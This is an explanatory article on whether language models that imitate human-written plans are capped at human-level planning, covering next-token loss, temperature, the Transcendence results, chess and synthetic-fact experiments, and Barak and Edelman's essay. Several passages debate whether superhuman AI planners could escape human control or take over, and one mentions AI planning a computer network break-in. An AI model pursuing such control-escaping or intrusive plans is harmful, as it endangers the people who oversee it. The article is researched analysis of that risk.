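# Whether learning from human plans limits language models to human-level planning

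## How language models learn from written plans, and what "human level" means

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it on an enormous body of mostly human writing, adjusting it to improve its estimates. In much of that writing, people make plans, recommend them or explain why they went wrong, and a model trained on it can produce a marketing strategy or a line of play in chess when asked.

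Researchers disagree about how good such plans can get. Some hold that there is a human ceiling, meaning that a system that learns by imitating human plans cannot plan better than the people it imitates. Others point to ways imitation might produce a model that plans better than those people. Some of the disagreement is substantive, but some arises because "planning well" can mean three different things and "human level" at least four, and because the commercial models people usually have in mind went through further training of a different kind.

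### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write any text, including a forty-page business plan, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

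Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it consists of next-token prediction on existing text. The text itself supplies the right answers. At each position the network makes its estimate, the next token of the document shows how good the estimate was, and a formula called the cross-entropy loss turns the result into a penalty. Over a passage of T tokens it reads

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$$

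where $w_{t+1}$ is the token that really came next and $\hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$ is the probability that the model had given it. If the next word was "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. Training changes the network's internal weights, a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the average. At the next position the model again receives the author's actual words as context, never its own earlier guess.

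This formula doesn't measure whether a plan is good. Suppose a corpus contains a hundred accounts of commanders in the same situation, of whom seventy attacked and thirty withdrew, and that withdrawing was the right decision. A model that gives "attack" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 on the word that names the decision. A model that gives withdrawal a probability of 0.95 chooses better, but its loss is 2.11, so training pushes towards the first model. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the human accounts, including the mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts its formal analysis of the human ceiling from this result.

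The person running the model can still influence its output by setting the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 1, the model draws from the probabilities it learned. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. For the commanders, a temperature of 0.5 raises "attack" from 70 to about 84 per cent, and near zero the model picks it almost every time. Zhang and colleagues apply the temperature to the probabilities instead of the scores, which gives different probabilities at intermediate temperatures, but near zero both versions pick the same option. A low temperature therefore makes the output more consistent, but it improves the output only if the most common choice was a good one. Few people set the temperature near zero for ordinary prose, because always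 picking the most likely token makes the text generic and repetitive.

The loss determines what training rewards, but not how the network achieves it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares confusing the two to calling humans mere reproduction machines because evolution selected them for reproducing. As an example, it describes research at the AI company Anthropic on how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the network represents the quantities involved as helices in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to make comparisons. Nobody could have predicted this method from the loss function alone. Similarly, a network might predict the next order in a campaign history by tracking supplies and terrain, or by learning how campaign histories usually go. Only experiments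 can determine which method a given network uses.

### What strategic writing contains

Large training corpora consist of web pages, books, encyclopedias, academic papers, computer code and social media. According to Jurafsky and Martin, one well-known collection of 156 billion tokens appears to be largely patents, Wikipedia and news, and people from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of such data. These collections have no separate category for strategy, so writing about plans is scattered through them. Importantly for this question, some genres of that writing record only the plan, while others also record what happened.

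A business plan is written before the event and sets out an aim, steps and projected figures. If the firm went bankrupt two years later, that fact is recorded in another document or not at all. Advice contains even less information, since it often gives a rule without an example of anyone following it. A forecast makes a claim that can be checked, but the outcome usually appears later in a text by someone else.

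Memoirs, military histories and post-mortems (the reports that organisations write after a failure) contain both the plan and its result, but they have their own biases. A retired general describing what he thought before a war already knows how it ended, and organisations rarely write post-mortems of projects that succeeded.

Whether a language model learns to predict outcomes from plans or plans from outcomes depends on which comes first in the text. Game records are the clearest example. The chess data of Zhang and colleagues contain about a billion games from the free server Lichess, each written as a string of moves followed by the result, such as 1/2-1/2 for a draw. The model sees no ratings or commentary. Because it reads from left to right, it must predict the moves without knowing the result, and then predict the result from the moves. When a memoir announces a defeat on its first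 page, the model instead learns to predict what a losing commander did.

Writers include some of the bad plans in training text on purpose. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks use wrong answers as teaching material. They found examples in a real pretraining corpus, including a demonstration of a common mistake in applying supply and demand. A model that has learned from such pages may continue the word "Answer:" with a wrong answer and an explanation of the error, which would be an excellent prediction of the text. Business schools similarly teach with case studies of failed mergers, so even a corpus of carefully selected, high-quality text would contain some bad plans.

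### Three measurements of planning

How well a model predicts text about plans is a different measure from the quality of the best plan anyone can get it to write, and both differ from the result when somebody carries the plan out.

Language models passed people at next-token prediction years ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 participants predict web text one token at a time. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for GPT-3, a leading model of that period. Even the smallest model tested beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who each made over 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent. The gap between people and models was much smaller on tokens that were whole words, for reasons that are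 unclear from the experiment. Despite their lead in prediction, the paper notes, these models were commonly considered worse than people at answering questions and writing code. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that a system can likewise beat humans at predicting tokens and still plan badly, and that part of its lead may come from having more general knowledge.

The best plan a model can write is harder to measure, because a single sample may fall short of it. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a measure called pass@k. They draw k answers to a problem and count it as solved if at least one is correct. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary performance, while pass@256 shows which problems the model can solve at least once in 256 attempts. The measure is meaningful only if k is limited. They concede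 that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. The measure also requires a way to check answers. Mathematics has answer keys and programs have tests, but an excellent business plan among 255 poor ones is useful only to someone who can identify it.

The third measurement is planning competence, meaning how well the plans reach their goals when carried out, rather than how good they sound. This is easy to measure in chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model play a puzzle move by move, give it the opponent's reply after each correct move, and credit it only if it gets the entire line right. A company's plan is harder to test because it takes years to play out and can't be rerun.

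Chess solutions are easy to check, so Shen and colleagues could measure how well models predicted human moves, how often they solved puzzles in one attempt, and how often they solved them within sixteen. They did this for one family of models, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). After pretraining on human games, the combination of model size and data that best predicted human moves for a given amount of computation was also close to the best at solving puzzles, in one attempt or in sixteen. During further training by trial and error, success in one attempt kept rising, while success within sixteen attempts stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell. A good score on one measure can therefore be decent or poor evidence about the others, depending on the conditions, and nobody has shown that the close fit found in chess after pretraining holds for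 plans about firms or wars.

### Four standards of human level

The lowest standard for human-level planning is matching the average author, weighted by how much each author wrote. A consultant with nine books therefore counts for far more than a quartermaster who wrote nothing down.

Next comes the best author in the data. Zhang and colleagues use the word transcendence for the case in which a model clears this bar, and they define it as

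$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the model, the $f_i$ are the people who produced its training data, and R is the average score over a range of test situations. Two features of the definition are easy to miss. The bar depends on the data: they capped the ratings of the players in their training games at 1000, 1300 or 1500, and a model could outplay everyone under such a cap and remain far below a master. And the comparison is with one person's average across all situations. Say one author scores 9 on logistics and 3 on negotiation, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 6. A model that scores 7 on both has transcended them, though on every single question one of the two would have done better.

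If those two authors worked together and divided the questions sensibly, they would score 9, so the best human team is a separate and higher standard. The members of a general staff or a good product team also argue and catch each other's errors, which no single author's text shows in full. The best human team is the relevant comparison for most practical worries about AI planning, since serious opponents and competitors are organisations.

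The last standard is the best plan that any human could find with unlimited time. No experiment can measure it directly. It is stricter than it looks, because someone with unlimited time could write out every possible plan of a given length and would then only have to recognise the best one. To beat this standard, a model would have to judge what plans lead to better than people could, however long they thought. A model that fell short might still produce in an afternoon a plan that would take humanity a thousand years to find, and for the people affected, the result would be much the same as if it had beaten the standard.

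Many arguments about whether imitation limits models to human level address different claims. Evidence that a model outplays all the amateurs in its data refutes the claim that imitation can't take a model past the best author, but a model trained by imitation might still fall short of a good team.

### Base models and later training

A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues text rather than answering questions as a chatbot does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that responds to a quiz question with another quiz question, because that is what tends to follow one. Chan and colleagues warn that a base model's output is therefore not a real attempt at a correct answer. A poor plan from a base model may be a faithful imitation of a poor planner, so it is weak evidence about whether the same network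 could have produced a better one.

Developers then train the model further. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on requests paired with good responses, so it is still imitation. Preference tuning shifts the model towards answers that people liked. Reinforcement learning departs further from imitation. The model writes several attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, whether or not a human ever produced anything similar. Shen and colleagues cite the extreme case of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned entirely from games against itself, while its predecessor AlphaGo started with human games. Arguments based on imitation cannot show that a system like AlphaZero is limited to human level.

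It is less clear how much reinforcement learning adds to a language model. Yue and colleagues found that it raised pass@1, but that base models overtook their further-trained versions at large k, by about 9 percentage points at k = 128 on one mathematics benchmark. They concluded that the training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a mechanism that would explain this. The standard method compares each attempt's score with the average of its group, so when every attempt at a hard problem fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In their experiments, plain reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. When they first added a few worked solutions from a teacher model, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points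 above the base models, which shows that the limit can be raised with outside help. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without a teacher made correct moves that had been almost absent more common on hard chess puzzles, though it also strengthened some wrong ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that such training mostly sharpens what the base model has but can extend it if it runs long enough.

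Whichever of them is right, a superhuman plan from a finished commercial model would not show that imitation was enough to produce it, because reinforcement learning may have raised the model's planning above human level. The question of a human ceiling is about what the first stage of training can achieve alone.

That stage has become harder to isolate. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes a pretraining mix of 6 trillion tokens. It says the developers deliberately included instruction data and "thinking traces", or written-out chains of reasoning, in the base model's training. If a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote such traces, a model that learns to predict them is imitating something other than a human planner. Chess experiments avoid this problem. Zhang's group and Shen's both pretrained their models from scratch on games between people and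 could choose how strong the players were, which is more control than anyone has over web text.

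## Two arguments that planning ability stops near human level

There are two main reasons to expect language models' planning ability to stop near human level. The first is that a model that faithfully imitates the people who wrote its training data will imitate their failures too, so it should plan no better than the best of them. The second is that accidents may affect the results of long-term plans so much that planning skill beyond that of capable people makes little difference.

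### The score of a perfect imitator

Zhang and colleagues state the data argument as a theorem with a simple setting. There are k experts. In a situation x, expert i gives the output y with probability $f_i(y|x)$, where an output could be a chess move or an entire plan. Situations come up at random, and each time one expert, picked with equal chances, responds. Nobody records which expert it was, so the training data follow the average of the experts' probabilities:

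$$\bar{f}(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

Each output earns a reward. For example, if a successful plan earns 1 and a failed plan earns 0, an expert's average reward R is their success rate.

The proof begins from the fact that, with unlimited data, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its data. If the network can represent any function, the trained model $\hat{f}$ therefore equals $\bar{f}$. The rest is arithmetic. Expected reward multiplies each output's reward by its probability and adds up the results, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

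$$R(\hat{f}) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \bar{f}(y|x)\, r(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some expert does at least as well as the model. This is Proposition 1 of the paper.

Suppose three planners succeed 70, 50 and 30 per cent of the time. A model that imitates them produces a plan typical of each one a third of the time, so it succeeds in (70 + 50 + 30)/3 = 50 per cent of cases. This is 20 points below the best planner, a lower limit than the phrase "human ceiling" suggests. A perfect imitator matches the best planner only if all the planners are equally good. More data or a larger network would not help, because the proof assumes unlimited amounts of both.

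The result is the same even though language models write a plan one token at a time instead of choosing it whole. If each next-token probability is correct given the text so far, their product is the correct probability of the complete text. When the opening paragraphs resemble the weakest planner's work, a perfect imitator continues as that planner would.

### Where the proof stops applying

The proof needs several assumptions, some of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as simplifications:

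- All the experts face the same situations, equally often.
- The model samples at temperature 1.
- Nothing in the prompt indicates which expert to imitate.
- The user takes the first plan the model writes, without choosing among several.

Each of these can fail. For example, people mostly write about what they know, so experts don't contribute equally on every subject. The two authors in the earlier example each score 9 in their strong field, logistics or negotiation, and 3 in the other. If both write equally often on both subjects, their imitator scores 6 on each, which is also each author's overall average. If each instead writes 90 per cent of the texts in their strong field, the imitator scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4 on both, well above either author's average, at temperature 1 and without any help from the prompt. The paper notes that this kind of weighting might allow transcendence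 but leaves the analysis for later work. Unequal contributions can also lower the imitator's performance. If the planner who succeeds 30 per cent of the time writes eight plans out of ten, and the other two write one each, the imitator's success rate falls from 50 to 36 per cent.

At a low temperature, the model's output no longer matches the average of the experts, because the model favours their most common choice. It can then beat every individual expert if the experts make different mistakes. The chess models in the paper outplayed their best training players only at low temperatures.

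The right prompt can also raise the model above the average. If the prompt restricts it to the best of the three planners, its success rate rises from 50 to 70 per cent, which only matches that planner's own rate. To do better, a user would need prompts that bring out a different planner for each kind of problem, or the model would have to extrapolate to a planner better than any in its data.

Choosing among outputs is more powerful in theory. If each draft has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of two drafts will succeed 75 per cent of the time. A judge who could always recognise the good one would already do better than the best planner. But the judge must be very good at evaluating plans, and drafts from one model may share the same flaw, in which case a second draft adds little.

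The proof also treats each output as a single decision with its own score, which matters when a plan has several steps. Suppose a new business needs a supplier and then customers. One founder always finds a supplier but never any customers, and another does the opposite, so neither ever succeeds. A model that ignores earlier steps and copies a random founder at each one gets both steps right in a quarter of its attempts. A model that predicts the founders better, by working out from the first step which one it is imitating, continues as that founder and always fails.

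Finally, the proof assumes that the model has seen every situation and matches the experts in all of them. This is unrealistic even in chess, where Zhang and colleagues point out that a game has usually reached a position outside the training data after about move 15. A plan for a new company in a new market is outside the training data from the start. In such cases, Proposition 1 sets no upper or lower limit on the model's performance, which depends on how the network generalises. The model might smooth over individual quirks and do better than the experts, or it might make errors that no human would make.

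The theorem is correct, but ordinary use of a language model violates most of its assumptions at once, so it doesn't establish a limit in practice. It does show that scale alone won't make a faithful imitator surpass the people it imitates. Anyone who expects a model to surpass them has to explain which assumption fails, and whether it fails by enough to matter.

### The ceiling as a working assumption

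Some people who train models use a looser version of the data argument as a reason to go beyond imitation. In the guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) starts from the premise that training on good examples teaches a model the form of an answer, and that it learns judgement from rewards a program can compute, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Verma still recommends getting imitation working before turning to rewards.

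This modest version of the claim allows a finished system to exceed human level, provided that something other than imitation takes it there. But Verma also titles one chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", where RL means reinforcement learning. If imitation stopped at human level and later training only made existing abilities more reliable, most of the limit would carry over to finished models. Neither premise is settled. Verma's runs used one or a few graphics processors, far fewer than a leading laboratory uses, and Cai and colleagues raised the limit in their experiments by adding a few solutions from a teacher model.

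### Chaos and the value of foresight

The world argument applies to any planner, however it learned. Barak and Edelman make it in their 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, as part of a case against the fear that AI systems will escape human control. Edelman also co-wrote the transcendence paper. The two accept for the sake of argument that AI will one day far outperform people in many fields, and they expect it to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking and marketing. They expect a much smaller advantage, if any, in running companies and countries.

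They distinguish these kinds of work by when anyone can judge the result. Engineers can test a bridge's design before building it. Nobody can be confident about a ten-year company strategy until the company has carried it out, and the outcome depends on many people whose behaviour is hard to predict.

Barak and Edelman illustrate the argument with a sketch, not based on data, of how much ability a forecaster needs to predict events at different distances in the future as well as possible. Events further in the future require more ability, up to some horizon. Past that horizon, events become so unpredictable that the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Their main example is the weather, where heavy computer simulation helps for days to weeks, after which forecasts drift back towards the seasonal average. They see a similar pattern in macroeconomic forecasting.

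The mathematics of chaos shows why skill could run out so quickly. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error δ grows at the rate λ, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, then the forecast is useful for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Because of the logarithm, even a huge improvement in precision extends the forecast only a little. If errors double every month, measuring the present a thousand times more precisely adds about ten months, and another thousandfold improvement adds another ten. Barak and Edelman claim only that societies share this sensitivity to starting conditions, not that they meet the formal definition of chaos.

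They compare two ways a company could use AI. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve something measurable, such as market share, and a human makes the decision. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that nobody can explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess whose benefit appears only after a long series of moves and replies. The company would have to follow this strategy blindly for years before seeing any benefit. They find little to no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because long chains of moves and countermoves break down when the world is unpredictable.

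The essay's evidence from human careers comes from Sweden, where the army tested recruits' cognitive ability. The figures below, from an earlier study by Dal Bó and colleagues, cover men in several elite occupations. The third column gives their distance from the average in standard deviations.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
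|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

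People who run companies and governments have the longest planning horizons, and most of them earn more than doctors and economists, but they score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in that ability, about 3 standard deviations above average. Leaders' actual scores are far lower.

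### Does extra intelligence help leaders?

The Swedish figures are weak evidence for this conclusion. Several readers of the essay pointed out that boards and voters select leaders for many traits, including charisma and experience. Very few people are outstanding at everything, so leaders will be only moderately above average on any one trait, even if more of it always helps.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose twelve independent traits matter equally, and companies hire people who are 3 standard deviations above average on the total. Those people will average only 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above the mean on each trait, which is almost exactly the figure for the heads of large Swedish firms. Nobody knows how many traits matter or how closely they are related, but the table is compatible with every extra bit of intelligence making a better chief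 executive. Average scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, which is slight evidence for this.

Barak and Edelman anticipate part of this objection. They write that companies might do better with smarter chief executives, but find it implausible that companies already paying so much would all overlook such an easy improvement. This reply assumes that companies can tell which executives are good. Yet in the same essay, Barak and Edelman describe the evaluation of chief executives as controversial and give Jack Welch as an example of how hard it can be to tell success from failure, even in hindsight. If boards can't identify the best leaders afterwards, high pay doesn't guarantee that they select them beforehand. In the discussion that followed, Edelman agreed that the comparison with chief executives might be the essay's weakest point, and added that good evidence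 on how intelligence affects long-term planning is very hard to find.

Data on people can also provide only limited evidence. The occupations in the table span less than one standard deviation, and an AI system might differ from people by far more than people differ from each other. Barak answered that a sudden benefit far beyond the human range can't be ruled out, but that nothing so far suggests one.

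One such difference is how much a leader can read. A chief executive who did nothing but read might get through a thousand pages of reports a day, and other people would already have summarized the information in them. An AI system could in principle work from a large retailer's original records and notice patterns that the summaries leave out. Barak and Edelman would give this work to AI tools with short-term tasks and keep a human in charge. But if the tools find all the options and work out which is best, the human has little left to decide.

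### Forecasting and steering

Another objection is that the argument from chaos theory doesn't apply to wealth and technology. A chaotic system eventually loses all trace of its starting point if its possible states stay within fixed limits, as they do for the weather. Wealth and technology have no such limits on the time scales that matter here, and both have kept growing over long periods. Someone who gains resources early can use them to gain more, and the advantage may last even if that person can't foresee the details. On this view, an AI system could still plan much better than people over the long term, because humanity is far from any physical limit on growth.

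Barak replied by separating the future into a trend and a chaotic remainder. He argued that a fairly simple rule describes the trend about as well as anything could, and that the remainder is noise to any predictor in the long run. He added that complicated rules tend to suffer more from noise than simple ones. The critic wanted a more rigorous version of this argument before accepting it. The critic also said that the results of fast processes influence slower ones, so a planner can start from the slow changes they want and work backwards to what to do now.

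The reply is more convincing for forecasting than for planning. Someone who wants to know the size of an economy in ten years may do best by extending a trend line. A planner needs to know which action makes a good result more likely, and can change course after each surprise. No sailor can predict the wind a month ahead, but a good one still crosses an ocean faster than a poor one by making better short-range decisions along the way. Barak and Edelman agree that ability helps with decisions at that range.

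Even if returns to planning ability diminish, the remaining gains can matter a great deal in a contest. A company with a 52 per cent chance of winning each encounter with a rival has about an 89 per cent chance of coming out ahead over a thousand independent, equally important encounters. The argument from chaos therefore supports a claim about single, distant outcomes better than it supports the claim that superhuman planners would gain little overall. One reader of the essay commented that the argument has to hold for every kind of elaborate strategy, because an AI needs to find only one that works.

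### Short-range training and long-range knowledge

The essay also applies to language models, since Barak and Edelman give next-token prediction as their standard example of training with a short-term objective. This might seem to imply that a model trained this way learns nothing about the long term.

One critic replied that language models, though trained to predict the next word, already understand a fair amount about how the world changes over longer periods, and that this understanding would probably keep improving. They can learn this because the training text covers long periods, even though they predict it one word at a time. A company history may describe a decision in one paragraph and its consequences ten years later in the next. To predict the second paragraph well, a model has to learn something about how such decisions turn out.

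The same critic conceded that AI systems face a "headwind" in complex skills that can only be judged over long horizons, since training can't supply much feedback on them. People face it too, since a chief executive might make only a handful of ten-year decisions in a career and see the results of even fewer. Much of what looks like long-term planning also consists of short pieces of reasoning about a distant goal, which a system can practise on problems with quick answers. The critic left open whether this also works for slower achievements, such as understanding a field deeply.

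Part of the essay's own argument supports the same conclusion. Barak and Edelman attribute most human progress to accumulated knowledge rather than individual brilliance. They argue that the crucial difference between Newton and Archimedes was that Newton lived later and had more predecessors to learn from. If so, a model that has read a large share of what people have written has the kind of advantage they consider decisive, though access to that knowledge does not guarantee the ability to combine it in a plan.

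### Limits on learning and limits on what there is to learn

The data argument is about a limit on what a model can learn from the people who wrote its training data, while the world argument is about a limit on how much there is to learn from anyone. Either can hold without the other. As Barak and Edelman note, chess programs on ordinary laptops are so strong that the best human players can't compete with them. Chess therefore leaves a great deal to learn above human level, so if a model trained on human games stops at human level, the cause is its training. When the task is to predict a fair coin, no one's skill limits the training data, but even a perfect learner will be right only half the time.

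The arguments also differ in the time spans they cover. Proposition 1 applies equally to a plan for next week and one for the next decade. The world argument applies only to plans beyond some horizon, and its authors expect AI to have a "sweet spot" at shorter ranges where it is very useful. Even if they are right about ten-year strategies, an AI system could be far better than people at planning a product launch or a computer network break-in.

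If the world argument is correct for some kind of plan, the data argument hardly matters for that kind. The best human planners would already be close to the best possible, so a model that only matched them would plan almost as well as anything could.

Researchers could in principle distinguish the two limits by training one system by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on the same task, then comparing the results of their plans. If the reinforcement learning system did far better, the human data had been limiting the imitation system. If neither could beat a simple rule of thumb, better planning might add little on that task.

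This comparison works least well for the plans in dispute. Barak and Edelman point out that reinforcement learning gets less useful feedback as plans get longer. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a ten-step plan reaches its end 35 per cent of the time and a fifty-step plan only 0.5 per cent. Unlike a chess program, which can return to an earlier position and try another move, a company can't go back and repeat a decade after its strategy fails. If both systems did badly at ten-year strategy, researchers wouldn't know whether the future was unpredictable or the training had failed.

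## Averaging out the mistakes of many planners

The proof that a perfect imitator can't outdo its best teacher assumes that the model samples at temperature 1. This is the easiest assumption to drop because anyone running the model can change the setting. If planners tend to agree when they are right and make different mistakes when they are wrong, a model that always writes the most common choice will avoid most of their mistakes. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistakes people make and, for a plan with several steps, on whether the model picks the most common next step or the most common whole plan.

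### Low temperature as a majority vote

Near temperature zero, a perfect imitator always picks the option with the highest average probability across the experts. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the people in the training data, although an option can win without a majority if it has more support than any other single option.

Suppose 40 per cent of chess players find the right move in a position and 10 per cent choose each of six wrong moves. The right move is then the most likely. If 40 per cent still find the right move but 50 per cent fall for the same trap and 10 per cent play something else, the most likely move is wrong. The table gives the percentage of the time that a perfect imitator plays the right move, with the temperature applied to the scores in the usual way.

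| Temperature | Mistakes scattered over six moves | Half the players share one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 29 |
| Near 0 | 100 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the model's success rate is the same in both situations. Lowering the temperature makes the model always succeed in one and always fail in the other.

According to Proposition 2 of the transcendence paper, a model that always picks its most likely option beats the best expert if and only if the model beats that expert at every temperature below some threshold. Whether lowering the temperature can take a model past the human ceiling therefore depends on whether choosing the option that wins the vote works better than following the best voter, which the proposition does not settle.

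Proposition 3 gives a case where a model outperforms the single expert it learns from. The expert picks an option at random with probability ρ and otherwise picks the best one. If there are ten options and ρ is 0.9, the expert picks the best option 0.1 + 0.09 = 19 per cent of the time and each other option 9 per cent of the time. A model that learns these frequencies exactly and samples at a temperature near zero will pick the best option every time. Proposition 4 applies the same arithmetic to ten experts who are each flawless in their own field and guess at random everywhere else. On any question, one expert knows the answer and the other nine spread their guesses evenly, so the right option again gets 19 per cent of the choices and each other option gets 9 per cent.

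These examples show that averaging out mistakes depends on the mistakes being random. Guesses spread evenly across all the options can never outvote the right answer, however few people know it. But real mistakes usually have causes, which can affect many people at once. For example, a capture that wins a piece but loses the queen two moves later tempts most beginners.

### Amateur chess players, outplayed by their imitator

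Only experiments can determine which kind of mistake is more common. Zhang and colleagues chose chess partly because its skill ratings are well tested. They trained a model for each of their three rating caps, 1000, 1300 and 1500, to predict game records one character at a time. Each model had 50 million parameters, far fewer than commercial systems have. The models get no picture of the board and no statement of the rules, and they can write an illegal move at any point. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

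To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at levels they had found to match Lichess ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. They repeated this at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The first model's rating was about 500 points above that of the best player in its training data. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead is expected to score about 95 per cent against the weaker opponent. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed 1500.

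The gain came from avoiding blunders in a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games that the 1000-rated model had played at low temperature, and for each of its moves they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move. Low temperature raised the estimate by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent. The difference was small in most positions but exceeded 5 points in a few. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move rose from 23 to 30 per cent. The model made about 38 moves per game, so avoiding one or two blunders in each could account for much of the improvement.

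The paper's explanation for the third model's failure is that a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 who makes many random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not play like a player rated 2000 who does the same. Removing the random errors therefore reveals stronger play only in the weaker players' moves. As evidence, the researchers measured how varied the human moves were in positions that came up more than a hundred times. Variety fell as the rating cap rose, as the explanation predicts.

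That evidence is thin, though. Games soon diverge, so the measurement mainly covers openings, and it counts harmless differences of taste as well as errors. The results might also mean that 1500 is about as well as a model of this size can play from text alone. All the models were the same size, and the two successful ones reached about the same rating despite learning from players 300 points apart. Training a much larger model on the players capped at 1500 would help to show which explanation is right.

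In the same paper, ordinary language models also scored higher at lower temperatures on questions about Wikipedia passages. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to chess, but the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it can't show that the models outperformed those people.

### A hundred experts who are usually wrong

Chess players' mistakes are partly shared and partly individual, and nobody controlled the proportions. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an artificial world where they could control them. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, an open database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that a model couldn't already know the answers. They then created simulated experts, each with a fixed chance of believing the truth about each fact. Otherwise the expert believed a corrupted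 version, with one name swapped for another of the same type, such as one country for another. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs of simple sentences stating what the experts believed.

With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model completed more than 80 per cent of them correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert, as expected from Proposition 1.

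The right answer wins a vote more reliably when there are more experts. Among 100 experts, about 20 know a given fact, and the other 80 hold independently chosen false beliefs about it. If there are fifty plausible wrong answers, each gets one or two votes on average, while the right answer gets about 20. Among five experts, one is right on average and the other four may each make a different error, so the vote is often tied.

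The number of possible answers also matters. When a question is open-ended, a group of bad planners can still produce a good answer by voting, because their errors may be spread over many different answers. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether a board should go ahead with a merger, has only one wrong answer. If planners are right about such a decision 20 per cent of the time, the other 80 per cent of their votes go to that wrong answer, and the majority will usually choose it. For voting to help on a yes-or-no question, the typical planner has to be right more than half the time.

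The experiment made the experts' errors independent by design, so it confirms that the mechanism works but can't show how often human authors' errors are independent. Abreu and colleagues write that errors are rarely uncorrelated in practice, because people outside a field often share misconceptions about it.

### Averages are not votes

An older argument, about the wisdom of crowds, applies to numbers instead of choices. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) lists noise as the first of five ways in which an imitator could outdo people. He notes that the squared error of an average estimate is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. Suppose three planners estimate that a project will take 8, 13 and 15 months, and it takes 13. Their squared errors are 25, 0 and 4, which average 9.7. Their average estimate is 12, with a squared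 error of 1. One planner did better than the average estimate, but nobody could have known in advance which one would.

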